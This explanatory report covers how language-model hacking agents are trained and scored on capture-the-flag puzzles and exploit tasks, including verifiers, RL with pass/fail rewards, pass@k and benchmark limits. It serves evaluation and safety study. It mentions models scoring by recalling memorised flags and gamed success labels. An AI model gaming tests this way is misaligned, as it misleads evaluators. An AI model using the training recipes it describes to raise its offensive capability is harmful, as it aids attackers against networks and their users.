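# Synthetic hacking training data and the offensive cyber capability of language models

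## What are capture-the-flag exercises, synthetic exploit data and success labels?

A capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise is a security puzzle. Its author builds a deliberately vulnerable system and hides a short string of text, the flag, inside it. A solver who breaks into the system submits the flag as proof. Teachers have long set these puzzles for security students, and teams race to solve them in public competitions.

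Researchers now give capture-the-flag puzzles to language models too, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 puzzles in InterCode-CTF, an early test from 2023. Two years later, *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had finished 25th of 368 teams in a leading live competition with newly written puzzles. By then, models were also being trained on such puzzles and on exploit tasks that software generates in bulk. A program marks each attempt only as a success or a failure. It is hard to say whether this training makes a model a better attacker, partly because the terms are ambiguous. Researchers call at least four kinds of material synthetic, and a model that does well on puzzles may or may not be able to break into a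 company's network.

### A flag behind a letter shift

A puzzle's author might take the flag `flag{plum}` and move every letter three places along the alphabet to get `iodj{soxp}`. The solver sees only that line, perhaps with a short story about a Roman messenger as a hint. There are only 25 possible shifts, so the solver can try them all by hand in a few minutes, and only one gives a line that starts with "flag". The solver submits that line, and a small program marks the attempt as solved if it matches the stored flag.

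That small program is the verifier, and its output is the success label, a single bit that records only whether the challenge was solved. Someone who found the answer on a website gets the same label as someone who worked through the shifts.

*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) describes a program that generates thousands of puzzles like this one. For the letter shift, the program picks a random number between 1 and 25, makes up a flag and shifts its letters by that number. A language model then writes a story around the result.

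Most puzzles are much harder, and players sort them into six customary categories. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, counted them across 323 usable puzzles from three common test sets, aimed at high-school, university and professional players:

| Category | What the solver does | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Works out what a program does without its source code | 84 |
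| Cryptography | Breaks a weak cipher or a badly used one | 83 |
| Miscellaneous | Anything else | 59 |
| Binary exploitation | Makes a compiled program misbehave, often through its handling of memory | 42 |
| Forensics | Recovers hidden or deleted evidence from files | 31 |
| Web | Breaks a website or web application | 24 |

About half of these puzzles involve reading code or breaking ciphers, and only 7% involve the web, so a model could raise its total score a good deal without getting better at attacking websites.

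The CTF format suits machine training because the goal is exact and checking takes almost no effort. One of Muzsai and colleagues' training runs involved about 8,000 attempts, and no expert had to read them. Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues' *unix-ctf* (2026), another program for generating puzzles, cites a "mechanical and unambiguous" reward as the attraction. Ordinary security work rarely offers such a reward. *AgentLSD* (2026), a study of how agents cope with deceptive material in a puzzle, notes that success in open-ended analysis can depend on judgement or even on reporting style, whereas many solvers can be given the same CTF puzzle. It also acknowledges that the flags are artificial and that the puzzles do not come from systems anyone relies on.

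*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two main designs for verifiers. In the first, the puzzle comes with a hash (a scrambled fingerprint) of a fixed flag, and the verifier compares it with the hash of the submitted answer. In the second, the system generates a new flag each time it starts. This prevents a solver from passing by recalling an old flag, but it can still pass by recalling the method.

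### Agents and how they learn

A language model only produces text, so to attack anything it needs an agent scaffold, which is software that runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. The model and scaffold together make an agent. The full record of one attempt, with the agent's reasoning, its commands and the system's replies, is a transcript, which most papers call a "trajectory". Attempts have limits, such as the 40 turns the agent gets in both of Zhuo and colleagues' projects.

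Developers can change a model's behaviour after its initial training in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples, such as transcripts in which an agent found the flag. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and training adjusts it towards those that earned more reward. Developers can use success labels to select the examples for fine-tuning or to supply the reward in RL.

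Much of the published work uses open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, because researchers can download, run and retrain them. Attackers can also retrain these models.

### From flaw to attack

A vulnerability is a condition that lets someone violate a system's security policy. This definition roughly follows the wording of *Vulnerability*, a reference page from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws. It covers bad configuration and design as well as faulty code. For example, if a photo viewer mishandles a certain kind of damaged image, the mishandling is a vulnerability even if nobody ever notices it.

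A proof of concept is an input that shows the flaw is there. For the photo viewer, it might be an image that crashes the program. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a test built on 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 software projects, runs each input on the software from before and after the repair, with crash detectors switched on. The input must crash only the unrepaired version, because one that crashes both may have triggered a different bug.

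An exploit goes further and uses the flaw to do something the system should forbid. For example, an image might make the program that opens it run the attacker's code. Getting from a crash to an exploit is often most of the work, because the attacker has to control what happens in memory and get past defences designed to prevent this. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) measured this step directly. Agents received 898 real vulnerabilities, each with a description and an input that already triggered the flaw, and had to achieve unauthorised code execution. With standard defences off and two hours per task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, fewer than one in five, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120. Stronger models have appeared since, but the gap is a good reason not to treat a score for reproducing crashes as a measure of the ability to attack.

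"Zero-day" is harder to define. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three definitions each for a zero-day vulnerability, a zero-day exploit and a zero-day attack, and warns that two people can agree that something is a zero-day without noticing that they mean different things. For experiments with models, the most useful sense is a flaw unknown to those who maintain the software. Google's threat analysts use a narrower sense. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) count a flaw only if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was public, and they found 90 in 2025. The agents in CyberGym found 34 zero-days in the wider sense, but Google would count only those that an attacker had also exploited before a patch was public.

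### Four kinds of synthetic material

"Synthetic" can mean that a machine invented the entire record of an attack, or only that a machine wrote the installation files for a puzzle a person devised in 2011. The difference affects what a model can learn from the material.

**Simulated transcripts** are the furthest removed from a real computer. Players' write-ups of their solutions survive from old competitions, but the vulnerable systems themselves mostly go offline. For Cyber-Zero, Zhuo and colleagues collected 6,188 write-ups and had a language model play both the hacker and the computer. As the hacker, it wrote reasoning and commands without access to the write-up. As the computer, it had the write-up and the flag, and it made up replies to the commands, with an occasional hint when the attempt stalled. None of the commands were run. A flag counts as "captured" here if two pieces of text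 match, so a transcript can pass that check while containing an error message that no actual machine would give.

In **exercises generated by a program**, the solver's code runs on a real computer and the ciphers or Linux system behave normally, but the flag, story and obstacle are invented for training. In unix-ctf, a language model proposes ways of hiding a flag on a Linux machine. Bradway and colleagues keep a method only if a search of the disk fails to find the flag in plain text and a matching recovery script succeeds. Of 750 proposals, 656 passed. Such a program can keep producing new flags, but the exercises are less varied than their number suggests. The 656 methods reduce to 155 distinct techniques, and the 5,000 training puzzles of Muzsai and colleagues come from 50 types of cipher problem. It is also debatable how much of this is hacking, since finding a string hidden in a file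 system takes knowledge of Linux but need not involve breaking into anything.

**Environments rebuilt from old competitions** reuse puzzles written by people and automate the setup. CTF-Dojo holds 658 puzzles from 50 competitions between 2011 and 2025. Setting one up again can take an expert an hour, but a language model wrote the necessary files in about half a second each, and 650 of the 658 systems passed automatic checks in all three trial runs. An agent's transcript from such a system contains real output from real programs, but the flaw is still artificial because the puzzle's author put it there for someone to find.

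**Real vulnerabilities repackaged as tasks** are another source of training data. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a team of agents to turn entries from CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, into more than 1,000 runnable training tasks. The agents took 48 minutes on average to reproduce a vulnerability, while experts report taking 5 to 24 hours. The flaws and the affected software are real, but the agents wrote the surrounding set-up, the tests and a task description in the style of a user's complaint. The goal of these tasks is to repair the flaw, so containing vulnerabilities does not make them attack training. In ExploitGym the goal is to attack, and the environment is also partly artificial. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the programs, planted a protected flag in each system and made it possible to switch the defences on or off. The systems held no customer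 data and had no administrator watching them.

### Score, capability and uplift

An exercise score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that the verifier marks as solved. Real-world capability is what an agent can do against software and networks that nobody set up for it to attack. Uplift is how much more people can achieve with a model than without it. Uplift leads to harm only if someone is willing to attack and a defence fails.

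Training that made a model quicker to spot exposed flags would raise its CTF score without making it better at breaking in. Milner and colleagues checked the transcripts of 1,435 CTF attempts by six models for evidence that the agent had broken something before the flag appeared. Depending on the test set, they found it for only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags. In other cases the flag was exposed, or the model recalled it from its training. Not all of the remaining flags are suspect, since human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 of the 127 flags that appeared only in its reasoning.

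A score can also overstate a model's ability to carry out a full attack even when the model has not memorised the answers. GPT-5 could not have memorised the competition puzzles it solved in 2025, but Reworr and colleagues wrote in the same report that AI still needed scaffolding and human guidance to link individual exploits into a complete campaign.

Uplift, the improvement people get from using AI tools, can lag behind what AI agents can do on their own. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a randomised trial commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted security challenges, half with AI tools and half without. The tools made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges even with AI. *AI agents put offensive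 cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) later tested Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent scaffold, on the same challenges with two newer models. It solved every CTF challenge in under an hour with little guidance.

The later result came from newer models working mostly without a person involved, so comparing the two cannot show how much of the earlier failure was due to the tools and how much to the people using them. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that offensive skills are now much more widely available. That seems plausible to the extent that a novice can hand the whole job to the agent, but measuring it would require a trial of novices using the newer agents.

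## How does a model learn from a pass-or-fail label?

A model learns what to do from the transcripts, and the label only helps developers decide which transcripts the model should come to resemble. Fine-tuning uses only the successful transcripts, while reinforcement learning can also push the model away from its failures. Both methods need some successes, which limits what a model can learn from either.

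### Imitating the successes

In rejection sampling, an agent attempts each task several times, and the verifier marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The developers discard the failures and use the remaining transcripts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

Zhuo and colleagues used this method with CTF-Dojo. Two models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3, produced 1,006 successful transcripts, but these covered only 274 of the 658 puzzles. The other 384 puzzles contributed no training data, even though the models had received hints from players' write-ups when these were available. To stop the easy puzzles from dominating, the researchers kept at most two transcripts per puzzle. They also dropped the longest ones, which left 486 transcripts.

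The models that learned from these transcripts had not produced them, but in the version *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes, a model imitates its own successful attempts. A model can learn a move from another model that it would never have tried itself, but it can't imitate its own successes unless it has some. *DeepSeekMath* also compared collecting all the attempts at the start with collecting new ones as the model improved. Collecting new ones worked better, mainly later in training, when the model's attempts had changed most. This method still treated all successes alike and didn't use the failures.

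### Comparing attempts within a group

*DeepSeekMath* introduced a form of RL that uses the failures too, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 or 0. Training then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the text of that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

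Suppose two of eight attempts recover the flag. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how much the eight rewards differ, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each success therefore gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or −0.58. The same calculation for other groups of eight gives:

| Successes in 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
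|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, the model learns nothing from the group because there is no difference in reward to compare. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with pass-or-fail rewards, the size of the update scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The model therefore learns most from a group when half the attempts succeed.

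The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to tasks that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Some variants of GRPO omit the division for this reason.

Researchers call RL with an automatic check "RL with verifiable rewards". *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model trained partly to reproduce real vulnerabilities, explains that the check must be accurate and deterministic and require little compute, because its output becomes the reward. A mistaken or gamed label would reinforce the wrong behaviour.

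### When success is rare

If a model solves a task 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has about a 92% chance (0.99⁸) of containing only failures. Only about 8% of groups contain a success, so most of the computing time spent on that task is wasted. Groups of 64 would raise the share to 47%, but each would take eight times as much computing time. If the model never solves the task, increasing the group size does not help.

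Very easy tasks also waste time. Bay and Yearick estimated from the solve rates of 215,608 maths problems that 44% of groups of eight attempts would either all pass or all fail.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) reports a physics experiment in which reward helped with a problem only after the model had found a solution to it by chance. Repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the model's success rate on them from 10% to 28%, but did not change its success rate on 293 other hard problems or on held-out ones.

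Developers of hacking agents have to make sure the model succeeds often enough for RL to work. Muzsai and colleagues limited their RL training to easy puzzles because successes on hard ones were too rare. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary user's account. They started with supervised fine-tuning on another model's successful transcripts, because RL "can only reinforce trajectories that occasionally succeed".

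A success label therefore works well for getting a model to do more often what it already does occasionally, but poorly for teaching it something it never does. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues more generally that, unless new attempts come from outside, RL mainly changes how often the model makes the attempts it already makes.

### What one bit leaves out

GRPO, in its basic form, gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a transcript the same advantage. Suppose an agent spends 30 turns on dead ends, then notices a badly configured file and recovers the flag. Training makes both the dead ends and the discovery more likely. An agent that does everything right until it mistypes the last command gets the same label as one that never got started. Over many attempts, the useful steps should appear more often in successes than in failures, but identifying them this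 way is slow.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how RL affects individual steps by putting a model from before and after RL in identical positions. They used a coding exercise and a small grid game, in which they could grade every move. The RL-trained model made the better move in only 47% of the coding positions and 43% of the game positions. When the researchers planted a mistake just beforehand, it made the better move about two-thirds of the time. It also solved the coding task from such positions in 38.5% of attempts, compared with 22.9% for the model before RL.

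So the training mostly improved recovery from errors, and its benefit shrank or reversed when the agent had only a few turns. Neither task involved hacking, but if the pattern carries over, such training should help more in a CTF puzzle, where a wrong command usually does no harm, than on a live network, where one wrong command can alert a defender.

Partial credit is an obvious remedy. *Mastermind* (2026) uses graded milestones instead of a pass-or-fail label to train on the real vulnerabilities in CyberGym. But someone has to define the milestones, and a useful step in one kind of attack may be irrelevant in another. Normann and colleagues decided against rewarding intermediate steps because they had no reliable check that worked across their types of task.

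The label also doesn't record how an agent succeeded. An attack that takes twice as long, crashes the service or sets off every alarm gets the same label as a quick and quiet one. Normann and colleagues added a small bonus for successes that used less computing time. Stealth is harder to reward because experts can disagree about what counts as noisy. *StealthBench* (2026) grades an agent's footprint, leftover traces and handling of stolen passwords separately from its success.

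### New ability or greater reliability?

Researchers have been arguing since 2025 about whether RL can create new abilities if it mostly reinforces what a model already does occasionally. Their evidence comes mainly from maths problems, and their answers depend largely on what they count as new.

Their usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In an invented example, a model solves puzzle A 5% of the time and puzzle B 2% of the time. RL raises the success rate on A to 60% but lowers the rate on B to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 3.5% to 30%, but the average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. This is because the original model would nearly always solve both puzzles at least once in 256 attempts, while the trained one never solves B.

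In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of crossover in maths, coding and visual reasoning. Models did better after RL when k was small, but the base models (the same models before RL) overtook them as k grew. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes existing solutions more reliable and can narrow the range of problems a model can solve. They found that imitating a stronger model, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

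Yang's October 2026 comparison of 20 released RL models with their base models supports the same conclusion. Yang split each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing before the length limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the base model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of maths and physics problems. This figure may be too high, because the base model might have solved some of those problems on a ninth attempt. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved and confirmed just five.

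Some of the base models' wins at large k could be lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that RL helped at every k by this measure. But luck can't explain all of the wins. Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to 25 school maths problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Guessing should matter even less in CTF puzzles, because a random flag is almost impossible to guess.

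The choice of training problems seems to matter more. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, and training on easier problems could lower it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a curriculum built around the limit of what the model could solve raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. These results are compatible with simple probability. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail it eight times in a row, but repeated attempts at such problems during training will eventually produce a success to reinforce.

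Earlier training may also affect the result. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to a model that had not yet imitated worked solutions, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. The paper suggests that in other experiments the model may have already seen solutions to the same questions, so RL did little except sharpen them. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found both effects in a model with a trillion parameters. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. Even so, the paper treats the knowledge a model gains before RL as an upper limit.

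*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment showing how small the change from RL can be. The base model wrote solutions to competition maths problems, but the researchers substituted the RL model's choice at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' first choices differed. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement from RL. Strengthening the base model's own preferences did not consistently do so. The base model could evidently write most of a good solution, but it needed the RL model's choices at a few positions.

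Getting better at individual steps can make a model much more likely to complete a long task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can produce new solutions by improving simple skills and combining them. Suppose an attack takes five independent steps. If a model gets each one right 30% of the time, the whole attack works in about 0.2% of attempts. If training raises each step to 80%, the attack works in about 33% of attempts, so the model gains a practical ability to carry it out without learning any new steps.

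Agent tasks are closer to hacking than single maths answers are, and experiments on them give somewhat more support to the idea that RL adds new ability. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model with RL and another by imitation, using the same 200 questions. They gave each model 64 attempts at each of 100 questions in which the second search depended on what the first had found. The base model solved 77 at least once, the RL model 81 and the imitation-trained model 73. The RL model's gain of four questions is small. The imitation result may not apply to CTF-Dojo's method, because Zhai and colleagues built their example transcripts from annotated answers instead of recording a stronger model's attempts. Zhu and colleagues also found that multi-turn RL kept agents ahead of their base models as the number of attempts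 grew.

There is less evidence from hacking itself. Normann and colleagues kept one family of tasks, which involved software containers, out of their training. With a limit of 20 rounds per run, their agent solved the test task from that family in none of ten runs after fine-tuning and in two of ten after RL. Google's larger Gemma 4 31B solved it every time without this training, which suggests that the smaller model mostly lacked the background knowledge. RL seems able to take a model beyond its starting point sometimes, but the gains have mostly been small, except where researchers chose the training problems carefully.

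The consequences of failure determine how much the distinction matters to an attacker. An attacker with a copy of the target software can run an agent with a 1% success rate 300 times in private, with a 95% chance that at least one attempt works. Someone breaking into a live network may get only one try before the defenders notice, so raising the success rate from 1% to 50% is almost as useful to them as a new ability.

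## How is hacking skill scored on capture-the-flag exercises?

Most studies of hacking training report scores on the same three sets of puzzles. The strength of their evidence depends on which puzzles are in the sets, how many attempts a model gets and what counts as an attempt.

### The three test sets

Each set collects puzzles from past competitions or teaching sites:

| Test set | Source of the puzzles | Level | Published | Usable |
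|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | picoCTF, an online teaching platform | High school | 100 | 91 |
| NYU CTF Bench | CSAW student competitions, 2017–2023 | University | 200 | 192 |
| Cybench | Four competitions, 2022–2024 | Professional | 40 | 40 |

The usable counts come from Zhuo and colleagues, who dropped the puzzles they could not get running for their Cyber-Zero project.

The levels describe the human players and are a poor predictor of how hard the puzzles are for a model. Before any hacking training, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 solved 60.4% of the school puzzles, 12.5% of the professional ones and 2.6% of the university ones. The mix of categories may explain some of this. Binary exploitation makes up a fifth of NYU CTF Bench but only two of the 40 puzzles in Cybench, where cryptography is the largest category. Zhuo and colleagues' average across the three sets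 is the share of all 323 puzzles solved, so the university set has 59% of the weight.

Cybench no longer distinguishes between the strongest models. For its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the model on 35 of the 40 puzzles ten times each, and it solved them all every time. The older Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 100%, although it reproduced only 67% of the real vulnerabilities in CyberGym, compared with 83% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that Cybench no longer provides enough information about frontier models, and its later report on Claude Mythos 5.1 has no CTF scores. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI has also retired its internal CTF test because it is saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the test to measure improvement.

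These reports give no scores for the other two sets, so it is less clear how well the newest models do on them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model that Zhuo and colleagues tested in 2025, solved 43.3% of the three sets combined, which left plenty of room for improvement. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing firm Armadin, said his agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. The newest models can probably solve the school puzzles easily, but Slater's remark is not enough to establish how well they do on the university set without published scores.

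All three sets can still be used to distinguish between the small open-weight models used in most training studies. Before hacking training, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 solved 13.3% of the 323 puzzles, and the 32-billion-parameter version solved 22.0%.

### One attempt or several

The simplest score, pass@1, is the chance of solving a puzzle in a single attempt. To estimate pass@k, researchers usually make more than k attempts and work out how often a random selection of k of them would include a success. If a model makes n attempts and c of them succeed, the estimate is:

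pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are failures.

Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, and k is 4. There are 70 ways to choose four attempts from the eight, and 15 of them include only failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. Over many repetitions, this formula is right on average. Treating 25% as the true success rate and calculating 1 − 0.75⁴ gives 0.68, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

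The formula can still mislead on a single puzzle when k is close to n. In this example pass@7 is 1, because only six attempts failed, so any seven must include a success. But a model with a true success rate of 25% would fail seven times in a row about 13% of the time. Averaging over many puzzles reduces this problem, as does making many more attempts than k.

Two very different models can have the same pass@1. A model that always solves a quarter of the puzzles and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 25%, and so does a model that has a 25% chance of solving each puzzle on any attempt. With 16 attempts per puzzle, the first model still solves 25% of them, while the second solves about 99%.

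The second model is far more useful to an attacker who can retry in private. Pass@k is the relevant figure for them if they can tell which attempt worked. That is easy when a successful exploit visibly takes control of a program, but if the agent returns sixteen plausible reports of a flaw and only one is correct, the attacker needs the expertise to pick it out. Pass@1 is more relevant for an attack on a live network.

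The amount of computing matters too, since k attempts use roughly k times as much as one. For SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering on privately written programs, OpenAI reported pass@4 along with the total output across all four attempts, which pass@4 does not measure. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks with about a quarter as much output as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 68.7%.

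Even pass@1 depends on how the model selects each token, so two papers could report different scores for the same model for this reason alone. For their main results, Zhuo and colleagues had each model take the most likely token at every step. This makes repeated attempts almost identical, so pass@k needs some randomness. Their trained 14-billion-parameter model solved 9.9% of NYU CTF Bench when it always took the most likely token, but with randomness its pass@1 was 7.7% and its pass@2 was 9.6%.

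### How little forty puzzles can show

After Zhuo and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on simulated transcripts, its score on Cybench rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. The score more than tripled, but the number of puzzles solved rose only from 2 to 7.

Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives 95% confidence intervals of about 1–17% for the first score and 9–32% for the second. These intervals treat the 40 puzzles as a sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. They are needed for claims about hacking skill in general, because a different set of puzzles could have produced a different score, but not for claims about these 40 puzzles alone.

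Overlapping intervals do not settle whether the training helped, because both versions of the model attempted the same puzzles. A paired sign test excludes the puzzles on which both versions had the same result and checks whether the rest favour one version more than chance would. In the best case for the training, the model kept its two original successes and gained five more. If gains and losses were equally likely, the chance of all five going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the model instead gained six puzzles and lost one, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be 0.125.

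So the Cybench result is compatible with a large improvement or with none. The combined result is good evidence that the model got better at puzzles of this general kind, because it went from solving 71 of the 323 puzzles to 108, and the intervals of 18–27% and 29–39% do not overlap. But only five of those 37 extra successes came from the professional set, so the combined result is weak evidence that the model got better at professional puzzles.

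A small set of challenges can be enough to tell two models apart if the difference between them is large. OpenAI built 22 CTF-style puzzles around flaws in real software, nearly all of them zero-days. GPT-6 Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. Even if Astra failed the one that Sol solved, a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.01.

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, averages five or ten runs of each model on its own CTF puzzles, so one lucky run has less effect on the result. Repeated runs don't make up for having few puzzles, however. Anthropic ran ten attempts at each Cybench puzzle it used, but the result still depended on only 35 puzzles.

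### Scaffolds, limits and faulty puzzles

A model has to operate its scaffold before it can solve anything. SWE-agent-LM-7B, a model trained to repair software, solved none of the puzzles in any of the three sets when Zhuo and colleagues first tested it. They read its transcripts and found that it was failing to follow basic instructions. Such a score provides almost no information about what the model knows about security. Similarly, a model trained on transcripts in the scaffold's format may improve partly because it has learned to use the scaffold.

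More capable models can score higher with a scaffold that prompts them to keep trying. Anthropic measured this with Claude Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, a test that awards up to 16 points for progress towards exploiting each of 41 real flaws. In one condition, the model decided when to stop. In the other, the scaffold prompted it to continue if it stopped early without full success. The same model averaged 11.80 points in the first condition and 12.61 in the second.

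Scores also depend on how long each attempt is allowed to run. EnIGMA, the scaffold that Zhuo and colleagues adapted, originally stopped each attempt after $3 of spending. They replaced this with a limit of 40 turns, because a spending limit gives cheaper models more turns. A turn limit is a sensible way to compare models, but an attacker would set the limit according to what the target was worth.

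Whether extra turns help depends on how the model uses them. The untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 repeated the same action three times in a row in 46% of its completed attempts across the three sets, so a higher limit might only have given it more time to repeat itself. Anthropic reports that outside testers who gave Mythos Preview CTF puzzles and cyber ranges found that its performance was still improving at their token limit. A capable model's score under a tight limit is therefore better read as a minimum estimate of its skill.

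Zhuo and colleagues found faults in 20 of the 340 puzzles in their copies of the three sets, about 6%. They repaired three and dropped the other 17. Seven of the nine dropped from InterCode-CTF relied on servers that had gone offline, and the other two required the model to look at an image. Most of the eight dropped from NYU CTF Bench lacked part of their network configuration.

Dropping faulty puzzles is reasonable, but it changes the denominator. A model that solves 75 puzzles in InterCode-CTF scores 82% if the researchers count 91 puzzles and 75% if they count all 100. That gap is as large as some of the improvements training papers report. Verifiers make mistakes too. Anthropic found that its Cybench grading had marked some correct answers wrong, and warned that its corrected scores might not match those it had published before.

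Because the puzzles all come from past competitions, a model can also score higher without any hacking if its training data included players' write-ups of the solutions. Zhuo and colleagues excluded write-ups of the competitions in the three test sets from their fine-tuning data, but Qwen3's original training data may have included them. If so, the scores before and after fine-tuning could both be too high, though the difference between them could still be roughly right. Comparisons between models from different developers are harder to trust, since one model may have been trained on many more of the solutions than another.

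### Models against human teams

A live competition with new puzzles largely avoids the problem of public solutions. Because people attempt the same puzzles, it also allows a comparison with human performance that a percentage alone doesn't provide.

Reworr and colleagues entered GPT-5 in three competitions in 2025. It finished 25th of 368 teams in the leading one, and 49th of 474 and 43rd of 518 in the others. It solved ten puzzles in all. The researchers either pasted the puzzles into ChatGPT or used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-5 had a little human help, because when ChatGPT produced a faulty solution, the researchers showed it the error message and it corrected itself.

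A model's percentile depends on which teams are counted. The team totals above include only teams that solved at least one puzzle. In the leading event, GPT-5's 25th place was in the top 7% of those teams and the top 4% of all 715 that registered. Anthropic reports that Claude came 297th in picoCTF 2025, which is in the top 3% of all 10,460 teams and the top 5% of the 6,533 that solved at least one puzzle. A high score does not guarantee a high rank. In another 2025 event, Claude solved 19 of 20 puzzles and finished 30th of 161.

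Comparisons of speed also need care. GPT-5 took 35 minutes on a cryptography puzzle that only 32 of the 368 teams solved. The median time for those teams was almost six hours, and the fastest took 25 minutes. But Reworr and colleagues measured the human times from when the organisers published the puzzle, so those times include any hours a team spent on other puzzles or asleep.

The largest comparison comes from Hack The Box, a company that sells security training. In November 2025, it gave the same 36 puzzles to teams with human-supervised AI agents and teams without agents, over 72 hours. Its March 2026 report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, covers the 120 AI-assisted and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one puzzle. According to its headline figure, AI-assisted teams solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams.

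That figure is the average of a separate ratio for each puzzle, so a hard puzzle that few teams solve can raise it a lot. If 50% of AI-assisted teams and 40% of human teams solved an easy puzzle, while 4% and 0.5% solved a hard one, the ratios would be 1.25 and 8. Their average would be about 4.6, even though the AI-assisted teams solved only a third more puzzles per team. The report also gives the average share of puzzles solved by teams that solved at least one. It was 27% for teams with AI and 16% for teams without, a ratio of about 1.7.

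Many of the human teams may not have tried very hard. More than half of those that attempted a puzzle solved none, and only 19% solved the average puzzle in the easiest group. AI's advantage was much smaller among serious competitors. When Hack The Box compared the top 5% of human teams with the top 5% of AI-assisted teams, the ratio fell to 1.69, although the AI-assisted teams finished individual puzzles about four times as fast. The best human team solved all 36 puzzles, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

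Hack The Box calls this a controlled comparison but does not describe assigning teams to the two groups at random. Teams that made the effort to connect an agent may already have been keener or more skilled, so the report shows how the two groups performed but not what the AI contributed. It also covers agents from late 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

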